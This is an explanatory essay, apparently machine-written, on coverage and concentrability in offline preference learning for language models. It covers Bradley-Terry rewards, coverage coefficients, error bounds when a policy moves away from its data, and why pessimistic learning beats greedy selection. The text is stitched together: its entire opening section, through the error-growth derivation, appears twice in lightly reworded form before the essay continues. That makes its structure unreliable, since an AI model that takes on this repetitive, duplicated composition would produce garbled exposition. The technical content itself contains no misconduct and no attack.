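# What coverage assumptions in offline preference learning imply for behaviour outside the training data

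## Preference learning from fixed data and how coverage is measured

Offline preference learning methods train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. "Offline" means that nobody labels new comparisons once training starts. The best-known use is in language models, where developers struggle to define a good answer but can easily ask people which of two answers is better.

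Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose good actions from historical records without running new experiments. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as typical applications. In both, the environment includes people, patients or students, whom nobody can simulate accurately and whom a bad experiment can harm. A learner can judge a new course of action only to the extent that the records contain something relevant to it, and this extent is called coverage. Whether any guarantee holds in a situation that no annotator saw depends on how one measures coverage and which policies one requires the data to cover.

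### From comparisons to a policy

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the now-standard setup. Prompts x come from a distribution that most theorems assume is the same in training and in use. A policy π, such as a language model, gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy π₀ is the model before preference training. It produces two responses to each prompt independently, and an annotator picks one.

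This setup treats a whole response, of any length, as one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend the simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*, arguing that the model's own choices are the only source of randomness from one word to the next, since the state is just the text so far. The drawback is that the set of actions, though finite, is combinatorially large.

To learn from the annotators' choices one needs a model of how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a true reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

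P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, annotators pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The model scores every response on a single scale, so it rules out cycles, as Song and colleagues point out. Annotators with different priorities could well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote, and no reward function of this kind can represent those preferences.

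Only the difference between two rewards appears in the formula. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Comparisons therefore provide no information about the absolute level of reward. An annotator who marks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers to a medical question leaves the same kind of record as one who chooses between two excellent answers. This does no harm if the only goal is to pick the best response to a given prompt, since the constant is the same for every candidate.

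The learner next fits a reward model r̂. It searches a class of functions, in practice a neural network with adjustable weights, for the one that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Theorems about this step usually assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true reward function. A richer class makes this assumption easier to satisfy, but the learner then needs more data to tell the candidate functions apart.

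Theorems also assume that rewards have a known bound, for practical as well as mathematical reasons. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at the ends. A reward lead of 5 gives the better response a 99.3% chance of winning, and a lead of 6 gives it a 99.75% chance, so the extra unit of reward changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. Comparisons therefore measure reward poorly when one response is overwhelmingly better than the other, which is a problem if the concern is catastrophic answers.

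Finally, the learner trains a policy π̂ to score highly under r̂, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Regret measures how far π̂ falls short of a comparator policy π_c that the analyst chooses. It equals J(π_c) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π over the prompt distribution. The comparator can be the best policy but need not be, and much of what follows depends on which comparators a guarantee applies to.

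### The coverage coefficient

The data contain what the reference policy tends to produce, but the trained policy will produce something different because training is meant to change its outputs. The natural measure of this difference is the ratio of the probabilities the two policies assign to the same response. Theorists summarize that ratio in two ways.

One can take the largest value of the ratio over all prompts and responses:

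Cmax(π) = max π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

Song and colleagues use this worst-case form for language models. Its minimum is 1, when the policy is the same as the reference policy. It is 2 for a policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time.

Huang and colleagues work instead with the average of the ratio over the responses that the new policy produces:

Cavg(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

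An average cannot exceed the maximum, so Cavg is never larger than Cmax. Xie and Jiang (2020) give a one-line proof of the corresponding fact for multi-step tasks in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. Cavg can be much smaller than Cmax. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 tries, the new policy gives it once in 10, and the probabilities of all other responses shrink in proportion. Then Cmax is 100, while Cavg is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.90, or about 10.8.

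The choice matters for rare events because the average form weights each ratio by how often the new policy gives that response. If the new policy gives some response once in a million tries and the reference policy once in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, yet it adds only 0.001 to the average coefficient. Guarantees that use the average form therefore apply to many more policies. But these guarantees are about average reward, which one terrible response in a million hardly changes.

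The idea is older than language models. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) studied a method that estimates the long-run value of each state of a system from sampled states. Their estimates were accurate on average over the samples, but they needed to know how much the errors could accumulate on the states a controller would visit. They compared the density of states that any sequence of policies could reach after m steps with the density of the samples, and took the largest ratio. This ratio measures how much the starting distribution "can get amplified" relative to the samples. They called the property concentrability.

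Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace the original definition to a 2003 paper by Munos and replace it with a much simpler one, a constant C such that no state-action pair is more than C times as probable under any policy, at any step, as it is in the data. The number of samples their theorems require is proportional to C. In preference learning with whole responses as actions, there is only one step, and the state is the prompt. The prompt's probability cancels from the ratio of policy probability to data probability, leaving π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

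### How error grows when the policy moves

A short derivation shows why this ratio determines what a learner can know. Nearly every guarantee in the field contains some form of this derivation.

Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y) be the reward model's error. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, so we choose the constant that makes the error average to zero over the reference policy's responses. The mean squared error on the data is then half the mean squared error on reward differences between two sampled responses, and the annotators' choices give evidence about those differences.

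The analyst wants the average size of the error under the new policy and knows only the error under the reference policy. Write w for the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). An average under the new policy is the same thing as a weighted average under the reference policy, with w as the weight:

E_π[|e|] = E₀[w · |e|]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Hence

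E₀[w · |e|] ≤ √( E₀[w²] · E₀[e²] )

One of the two factors w in E₀[w²] converts the average back into an average under the new policy, so E₀[w²] = E_π[w], which is the average coverage coefficient. Putting the pieces together:

**expected error under the new policy ≤ √( Cavg(π) × mean squared error on the data )**

Suppose the reference policy gives a response probability 0.001 and a new policy always chooses it. The probability ratio for that response is 1,000, so both forms of the coefficient equal 1,000. If the reward model has a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the data, its typical error there is only 0.01, but the inequality permits an expected error of √(1,000 × 0.0001), or about 0.32, under the new policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is nearly a third of the scale.

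A reward model could be almost exact on every other response and 0.32 too high on this one, so the result is not an artefact of a loose proof. This response comes up once in 1,000 draws and its squared error is about 0.1, so it contributes 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to the mean squared error, which accounts for the entire figure. Testing on fresh samples from the reference policy would give the same low error.

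More data reduces the permitted error, and the coefficient determines how much data is needed. Lowering the permitted error from 0.32 to 0.01 requires a thousandfold reduction in mean squared error, to one ten-millionth. In bounds of the kind that Jiang and Xie review, mean squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the learner needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

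Jiang and Xie also state that the mean squared error under the new policy is at most the worst-case coefficient, Cmax, times the mean squared error on the data. This result requires a stricter condition but gives a stronger conclusion, because squaring gives more weight to large errors on a few responses.

Both results give upper limits on error, and the real error may be far smaller. The derivation uses nothing about the reward model except its average accuracy. A reward model that has learned a sound general rule may well be right about responses it has hardly seen, and coverage conditions that use shared features can account for some of this. Errors of opposite sign also cancel in an expected reward, while the derivation adds their absolute values. I would read 0.32 as a value the evidence doesn't rule out, not as an estimate of the likely error.

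## Preference learning from fixed data and how coverage is measured

Offline preference learning methods train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. "Offline" means that nobody labels new comparisons once training starts. The best-known use is in language models, where developers struggle to define a good answer but can easily ask people which of two answers is better.

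Most of the theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose good actions from historical records without running new experiments. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials and online education as typical applications, where the environment includes people who are hard to simulate accurately and whom a bad experiment could harm. A learner can judge a new course of action only to the extent that the records contain relevant information, and this extent is called coverage. Whether any guarantee holds in a situation that no annotator saw depends on how one measures coverage and which policies one requires it for.

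### From comparisons to a policy

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the standard setup in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Prompts x come from a distribution that most theorems assume is the same in training and in use. A policy π, such as a language model, gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy π₀ is the model before preference training. It produces two independent responses to each prompt, and an annotator picks one.

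This formulation treats a whole response as one action, however long it is. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, defend the simplification by arguing that the state is just the text so far, and that the only randomness between one word and the next comes from the model's own choices. The resulting set of actions is finite but combinatorially large.

To learn from the annotators' choices one needs a model of how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a true reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes directly, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the gap between two rewards:

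P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to pick either. When the rewards differ by 1, annotators pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, about 88%. As Song and colleagues point out, the model rules out cyclic preferences because it scores every response on a single scale. A pool of annotators with different priorities could well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority, and no reward function of this kind can represent that.

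The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of reward. An annotator who marks the less dangerous of two dangerous answers to a medical question leaves the same kind of record as one who chooses between two excellent answers. This does no harm if the only goal is to pick the best response to a given prompt, since the constant is the same for every candidate.

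The learner then fits a reward model r̂ by searching a class of functions, in practice a neural network with adjustable weights, for the one that makes the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Theorems about this step usually assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function is in the class. A richer class makes this assumption easier to satisfy, but the learner then needs more data to tell the candidates apart.

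Theorems also assume, for practical as well as mathematical reasons, that rewards have a known bound. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at the ends. A reward lead of 5 gives the better response a 99.3% chance of winning and a lead of 6 gives it 99.75%, so the extra unit of reward changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. Comparisons therefore measure reward poorly when one response is overwhelmingly better than the other, which is a weakness if the concern is catastrophic answers.

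Finally, the learner trains a policy π̂ to score highly under r̂, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Analysts evaluate π̂ by its regret, J(π′) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the expected true reward of a policy π over the prompt distribution and π′ is a comparator policy they choose. The comparator can be the best possible policy, but it doesn't have to be.

### The coverage coefficient

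The data contain what the reference policy tends to produce. The trained policy will produce something different, because training is meant to change the policy's output. The natural measure of this difference is the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to a response, which theorists summarize in two ways.

One can take its largest value over all prompts and responses:

Cmax(π) = max π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

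Song and colleagues use this worst-case form for language models. Its minimum value is 1, reached when the policy is the reference policy. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives half the time, the value is 2.

Huang and colleagues work instead with the average of the ratio over the responses that the new policy produces:

Cavg(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Cavg is never larger than Cmax, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding fact for multi-step tasks. Cavg can be much smaller than Cmax. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 tries, the new policy gives it once in 10, and the probabilities of all other responses shrink in proportion. The worst-case coefficient is 100, while the average coefficient is 0.1 × 100 plus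 0.9 × 0.90, or about 10.8.

The choice matters for rare events because the average form weights each ratio by how often the new policy gives that response. If the new policy gives some response once in a million tries and the reference policy once in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, yet it adds only 0.001 to the average coefficient. Guarantees that use the average form therefore apply to many more policies. But they only cover average reward, which also hardly changes if one response in a million is terrible.

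The idea is older than language models. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) studied a method that estimates the long-run value of each state of a system from sampled states. Their estimates were accurate on average over the samples. To find how large the errors could become on the states a controller would visit, they took the largest ratio of the density of states that any sequence of policies could reach after m steps to the density of the samples. This ratio measures how much the starting distribution "can get amplified" relative to the samples. They called the property concentrability.

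*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) traces the original definition to a 2003 paper by Munos and replaces it with a much simpler one, a constant C such that no combination of state and action is more than C times as probable under any policy, at any step, as it is in the data. The sample sizes in its theorems grow in proportion to C. In preference learning with whole responses as actions, there is only one step and the state is the prompt. The prompt's probability cancels, so the ratio that C bounds is π(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

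### How error grows when the policy moves

A short derivation explains why this ratio determines what a learner can infer, and it recurs in various forms throughout the field.

The reward model's error is e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r(x, y). Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so we can choose that constant to make the error average zero over the reference policy's responses. The mean squared error on the data is then exactly half the mean squared error on the difference in reward between two sampled responses, which is what the annotators' choices give evidence about.

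The analyst wants the average size of the error under the new policy and knows only the error under the reference policy. Write w for the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). An average under the new policy is the same thing as a weighted average under the reference policy, with w as the weight:

E_π[|e|] = E₀[w · |e|]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Hence

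E₀[w · |e|] ≤ √( E₀[w²] · E₀[e²] )

One of the two factors w in E₀[w²] converts the average back into an average under the new policy, so E₀[w²] = E_π[w], which is the average coverage coefficient. The result is

expected error under the new policy ≤ √( Cavg(π) × mean squared error on the data )

If the reference policy gives a response probability 0.001 and a new policy always chooses that response, the ratio is 1,000 for everything the new policy produces, so both forms of the coefficient equal 1,000. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the data has a typical error of only 0.01 there, but the inequality permits an expected error of √(1,000 × 0.0001), or about 0.32, under the new policy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is nearly a third of the scale.

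A better proof would not remove the problem, because a reward model could be almost exact on every other response and 0.32 too high on this one. This response comes up once in 1,000 draws, so its squared error of about 0.1 contributes 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 to the mean squared error, which accounts for the entire figure. Testing on more samples from the reference policy would give the same low error.

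More data reduces the permitted error, but the amount needed depends on the coefficient. Lowering that error from 0.32 to 0.01 requires a thousandfold reduction in mean squared error, to one ten-millionth. In bounds of the kind that Jiang and Xie review, mean squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the learner needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

Jiang and Xie also state that, for the worst-case coefficient Cmax, the mean squared error under the new policy is at most Cmax times the mean squared error on the data. This bound requires a stricter condition, but its conclusion is stronger because squaring gives more weight to large errors on a few responses.

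Both results are upper limits, so the figure of 0.32 is an error that the evidence does not rule out, not a forecast. The real error may be far smaller. The derivation uses only the reward model's average accuracy, but a reward model that has learned a sound general rule may well be accurate on responses it has hardly seen. Conditions that use features shared between responses can capture part of this generalisation. Errors of opposite sign also cancel in an expected reward, but the derivation adds their absolute sizes.

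### One policy or every policy

Suppose the learner simply picks the policy that scores highest under the reward model, and write Ĵ(π) for a policy's expected score. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least as high as Ĵ(π′), the regret splits into two errors:

regret ≤ [J(π′) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The left bracket is how much the reward model undervalues the comparator, and the right bracket is how much it overvalues the learned policy. The undetermined constants cancel between the brackets, and the inequality applies to each bracket with the coefficient of the policy in it.

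It seems reasonable to require that the data cover the comparator, since a learner cannot discover that a way of answering is good from records that never contain it. Coverage of the learned policy is harder to ensure, because that policy depends on the data, including its chance features, and a search for high scores favours responses whose scores are too high. Nobody controls this coverage directly, as Jiang and Xie observe for multi-step tasks. An analyst who wants a guarantee in advance therefore has to assume that the data cover every policy the learner might output.

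All-policy concentrability requires the coverage coefficient to stay below some manageable number for every policy in the class that the learner searches. Single-policy concentrability requires this for only one comparator policy. Either condition can use the worst-case or the average form of the coefficient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tabulates what different algorithms need. Classical methods that act directly on their estimates need all-policy coverage, while pessimistic methods, which choose the policy whose worst plausible value is highest, need coverage only of the optimal policy. Jiang and Xie give a regret bound for each condition. Both bounds scale with the square root of the coefficient divided by the number of samples, but the all-policy bound uses the largest coefficient in the class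 and the single-policy bound uses only the comparator's.

The two assumptions differ enormously in practice. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses Go as an example. Almost every position is reachable under some policy, so even data spread evenly over all positions and moves leave a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. The coefficient can also be very large for free text. If the reference policy gives each successive word of a 100-word response a probability of one half, the whole response has probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A policy that always produces that response then has a coefficient of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number.

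Better data collection doesn't make all-policy concentrability plausible for a broad class of policies either. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the lowest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. If a prompt has N possible responses and the class contains, for each response, a policy that always gives it, coverability is at least N, because any data distribution must give some response a probability of 1/N or less. For language models, all-policy concentrability is plausible only if the class of policies is narrow, for instance because training keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

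Single-policy concentrability is a much easier assumption to satisfy, but its guarantee is easy to overstate. The guarantee holds only against comparator policies that the data cover. The reference policy always covers itself, with a coefficient of 1, so a learner with this guarantee and enough data will do little worse than the model it started from, as Huang and colleagues also point out. Suppose, though, that the reference policy almost never handles some emergency well. Any policy that does handle it well has a huge coefficient, and the remaining comparators handle it about as badly as the reference policy, so the learner can satisfy the theorem in full and still be useless in the emergency.

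Whether single-policy concentrability is enough for a guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. When Huang and colleagues replace that model with general preferences, which may be cyclic, and look for an equilibrium between policies, they prove that single-policy concentrability is not enough. They do prove a guarantee under a stronger condition that is still much weaker than all-policy coverage.

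### When the coefficient is infinite

If the new policy gives some response that the reference policy never gives, the ratio has a zero in its denominator. Jiang and Xie treat a non-zero number divided by zero as infinite, so the right-hand side of the inequality becomes infinite. The inequality then gives no finite bound on the reward model's error under that policy, even if the reward model fits the data perfectly and the data set grows without limit. The error could be zero or as large as the range of possible rewards.

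A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, and Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy never does. The coefficient can still be too large to be useful, however. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error of 0.0001, the permitted error reaches 1 when the coefficient reaches 10,000. Beyond that point, the inequality excludes nothing, so a finite coefficient is as uninformative as an infinite one until more data are collected.

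Realizability does not make up for missing coverage. Two reward functions can agree on every response in the data and disagree completely about a response missing from it. If the class contains both and one of them is the true reward function, realizability holds, but more comparisons from the same source cannot show which one is true.

Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task. From the starting state, action L leads to state B, where the reward is certain. Action R leads to state C, where one of two actions earns the same reward and the other earns nothing, but the data don't show which is which. A perfectly informed agent would be indifferent between L and R. The learner has unlimited data on the starting state and B, its function classes contain the right answers, and the data cover the optimal policy that takes L. But without regularization to keep it near the data, the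 learner cannot tell the two routes apart, so it may take R and then have to guess which action earns the reward.

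## A response that annotators rarely saw: why greedy learning fails and pessimism works

Suppose a model can give two responses to a prompt, and annotators score each response from 0 to 1 instead of comparing them. They have scored response A 5,000 times, with an average of 0.8. They have scored response B once, with a score of 1. Most people would have given B a 0, and its true average is 0.25. A greedy learner picks the response with the highest observed average, so it picks B, whose true average is about 0.55 lower than A's.

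A learner can avoid this mistake by subtracting a penalty from each average. The penalty is large when there are few scores and shrinks as scores accumulate. The result is a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average very probably exceeds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, take their penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent scores can stray from its true value:

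b(y) = √( log(2M/δ) / (2N(y)) )

Here N(y) is the number of scores for response y, M is the number of possible responses, and δ is the accepted chance that some bound is wrong. With two responses and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.02 for A and 1.48 for B. The lower confidence bounds are therefore 0.78 and −0.48, so the learner picks A.

### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

B's single score was an unbiased estimate of its true average. The bias comes from choosing the maximum, because a response is more likely to have the highest score if its error is positive. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect spurious correlation, since the learner's choice and the estimation errors both depend on the same data. If 100 responses all have a true reward of 0 and each has one score with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will overestimate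 the true reward by about 2.5 on average.

The problem gets worse as the number of rare responses grows. With 20 responses like B, each scored once, the chance that at least one of them gets a 1 is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A language model can produce far more than 20 rare responses to any prompt.

Extra data on A does not help. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any data set size of at least 500 scores, there is a bandit problem (a choice among actions with unknown average rewards) in which the best action supplies at least 91% of the data and the greedy choice still loses nearly 0.3 on average. But the problem changes with the size of the data set. In a fixed problem with a short list of responses, annotators would eventually score B often enough to show that it is worse. With free text, a larger sample also brings in new responses that appear only once.

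### The general argument

The argument for pessimism takes two lines and applies to far more than bandits. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy, as before, and let J⁻(π) be an estimate that never exceeds it, for any policy in the class. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest J⁻. Then for any comparator policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − J⁻(π̂) ≤ J(π′) − J⁻(π′)

The first inequality holds because J⁻(π̂) is no higher than J(π̂). The second holds because π̂ maximizes J⁻, so J⁻(π̂) is at least J⁻(π′). The right-hand side is the amount by which the estimate undervalues the comparator, and it does not involve the learned policy.

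In practice J⁻ is usually an ordinary estimate Ĵ minus a penalty b. If the error of Ĵ is at most b for every policy, J⁻ is a valid lower estimate and undervalues the comparator by at most 2b(π′). Hence

regret ≤ 2b(π′)

The greedy learner needs all-policy coverage because its regret also includes the amount by which the reward model overvalues the learned policy. With pessimism, this term is zero or negative, so the data only needs to cover the comparator policy.

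J⁻ must still be valid for every policy, but it needs to be accurate only for the comparator. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the data contain nothing about some policy, the learner can assign that policy a value of 0, which is a valid lower estimate because it cannot be too high. An accurate estimate does require data, so the data need to cover only the comparator.

The inequality also holds for all comparators at once, so the learned policy earns at least J(π′) − 2b(π′) for whichever π′ makes this bound largest. A decent policy that the data covers well may therefore give a stronger guarantee than an excellent policy that the data covers poorly.

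Pessimism can therefore make the learner reject a better response. Suppose there is also a response C with a true average of 0.9, and annotators have scored it 20 times, with an observed average of 0.9. Its penalty is about 0.35, so its lower confidence bound is 0.55 and the learner stays with A, whose true average is 0.1 lower than C's. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids regions with uninformative data even if the true value there might be high.

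The same reasoning works for goals other than average reward. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) applies it to measures of risk that depend on the whole distribution of rewards, and the regret bound again involves estimation error only for the optimal policy. The risk measure must not change too abruptly with the distribution, and the bound grows with the measure's sensitivity to such changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average of the worst 0.1% of outcomes can change by up to 1,000 times the error in the estimated distribution. A learner can therefore be pessimistic about rare disasters, but it needs very precise estimates.

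Pessimism works only if the penalty is large enough to cover the estimation error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid penalty for independent scores in a known range, but no comparably simple formula exists for a neural network. Che describes a common substitute from reinforcement learning, which trains two networks to estimate the same value and uses the lower estimate. The lower estimate equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them, so the penalty grows with their disagreement. One could do the same with two reward models, but if both make the same mistake about a rare response, the gap is small and the penalty doesn't cover the error.

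### How much data pessimism needs

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a bandit problem in which the best action makes up a fraction 1/C of the data on average, where C is the single-policy coverage coefficient. With N samples, the lower-confidence-bound method has an expected regret of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor. If the best response appears once in 1,000 samples, a million samples give an expected regret of about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms.

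They also prove that when C is at least 2, no method can improve on a worst-case regret of √(C/N) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When C is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data, so a learner who knows this can pick the most common action, and its regret falls exponentially with N. No single penalty setting makes the lower-confidence-bound method optimal in both cases. As the penalty grows, the method approaches picking the most common action, and as it shrinks, the method becomes greedy.

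With S different prompts, where S is at least 2, the regret is of order

√( S(C − 1)/N ) + S/N

again up to logarithms, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every C ≥ 1. The S/N term comes from prompts for which the data never contain the best response. It remains even when C = 1, so that every record shows an expert's choice, because the expert may not have met every prompt yet.

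These results describe growth rates, and the constants can be very large. In the theorem for several prompts, the penalty is √(2,000 · log(2SM/δ) / N(x, y)), with δ set to 1/N. With 100 prompts (S), 10 responses to each (M) and a million samples (N), a response needs more than 42,000 scores before its penalty drops below 1, the full range of rewards. If the samples were spread evenly, each response would have only 1,000 scores.

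*Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) provides a lower bound on expected regret for problems in which the data-collecting policy gives the optimal policy's response with probability at least p at every prompt. For any learning method, pessimistic or not, there is such a problem with an expected regret of at least 0.12 · √(D/(pT)), where T is the number of records and D measures how varied the policies in the class are. If p = 0.001, D = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.12.

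A bound that grows with the number of prompts is of little use for language models, since users rarely send the same prompt twice. Jin and colleagues avoid this growth by assuming that rewards depend linearly on d known features of the situation and action. Their penalty is large when an action's features point in a direction that is rare in the data. If the data cover the optimal policy well enough, regret in a one-step problem is of order d^(3/2)/√K for K records, up to logarithmic factors. For tasks of H steps, the bound is multiplied by H², and the method subtracts a penalty at every step.

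Their upper bound does not assume that the data are varied. The experimenter can choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as the rewards and next states come from the environment where the policy will operate. Their lower bound shows that for any algorithm there is a problem and a data set where regret is at least a constant times the uncertainty about the optimal policy's actions. The two bounds differ by a factor that grows with d and H, so pessimism is close to optimal, but not exactly optimal.

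It is less clear whether these lower bounds single out pessimism. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) studies methods that rank actions by their estimated reward plus or minus some adjustment for uncertainty. It proves that, with an appropriate adjustment, any such method is nearly optimal in the usual worst-case sense. This is compatible with the failure of the greedy choice, because worst-case optimality depends on which problems are considered. If they include problems where the best action is almost absent from the data, every method does badly, and the worst case hardly distinguishes between them. Pessimism has an advantage when the data cover the best action well, which the paper captures with a weighted worst-case criterion. The case for pessimism therefore depends on expecting the data to cover good responses well.

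### Pessimism with human comparisons

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the method from scores to preferences. It assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, φ can come from the network's last hidden layer. The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the list of weights that makes the annotators' choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.

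A comparison provides information only about the difference between the features of two responses. The matrix Σ, which is the average of (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))ᵀ over the n comparisons, records how much the data vary in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the confidence set

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

where f² = c · [(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²]. Here c is a constant, B limits the size of θ, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the set finite in directions the data never measure. The set is an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they seldom did.

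γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward gap that the assumptions allow. The curve flattens as the gap grows, so γ falls from close to 1/4 when the maximum gap is very small to about 1/150 when it is 5. The required number of comparisons grows with 1/γ², so a maximum gap of 5 requires about 1,400 times as many comparisons as a very small one for the same bound.

The pessimistic maximum-likelihood algorithm evaluates each policy with whichever weights in the confidence set are least favourable to it, then picks the policy with the highest result. For an ellipsoid, this minimum has a simple formula. Write m(π) for the average features of the responses that π gives, and v for a fixed reference vector, explained below. The pessimistic value is

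J⁻(π) = θ̂·(m(π) − v) − f · Λ(π), where Λ(π) = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(m(π) − v)‖

This is again an estimate minus a penalty, and the general argument gives the upper bound

regret ≤ 2f · Λ(π′)

for any comparator π′. Λ(π′) plays the part of the coverage coefficient. It is small if the comparisons vary substantially in the direction from v to the comparator's average features.

The reference vector matters because comparisons leave the absolute level of reward undetermined. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives no information about the first weight, however many comparisons there are. If v = 0, the penalty includes the uncertainty about that weight, and Λ for the response (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches 0. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards, so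 it doesn't affect which response is better. Setting v = (1, 0) removes this weight from the penalty, leaving the vector (0, 1), for which Λ is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

### A problem where the greedy policy keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with one prompt and four responses in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average at every sample size above 1. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is 0 for all four responses, so the third weight doesn't affect any reward.

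| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one case. These two responses differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates the second weight well. The only evidence about the first weight comes from the one comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 has a reward one unit higher than response 2, but under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator picks response 2 with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

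When that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the first weight is positive, except in the rare cases where response 1 wins nearly all its comparisons. A positive first weight ranks response 1 above response 4, and response 2 above response 3. The greedy policy therefore picks response 1 or 2, and loses at least 1 compared with response 4. In their proof, Zhu and colleagues multiply 0.26 by 0.5, a cautious probability that the other comparisons turn out normally, and by the loss of 1, to get 0.13. That step assumes more than 500 comparisons, but the example also works with fewer, because the misleading result is just as likely.

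More comparisons do not help because the construction keeps only one comparison between responses 2 and 3, however large n becomes. If a fixed percentage of comparisons included that pair, the greedy policy would eventually recover. A data set may grow in practice without adding comparisons of an important pair if developers keep collecting ratings on the same material.

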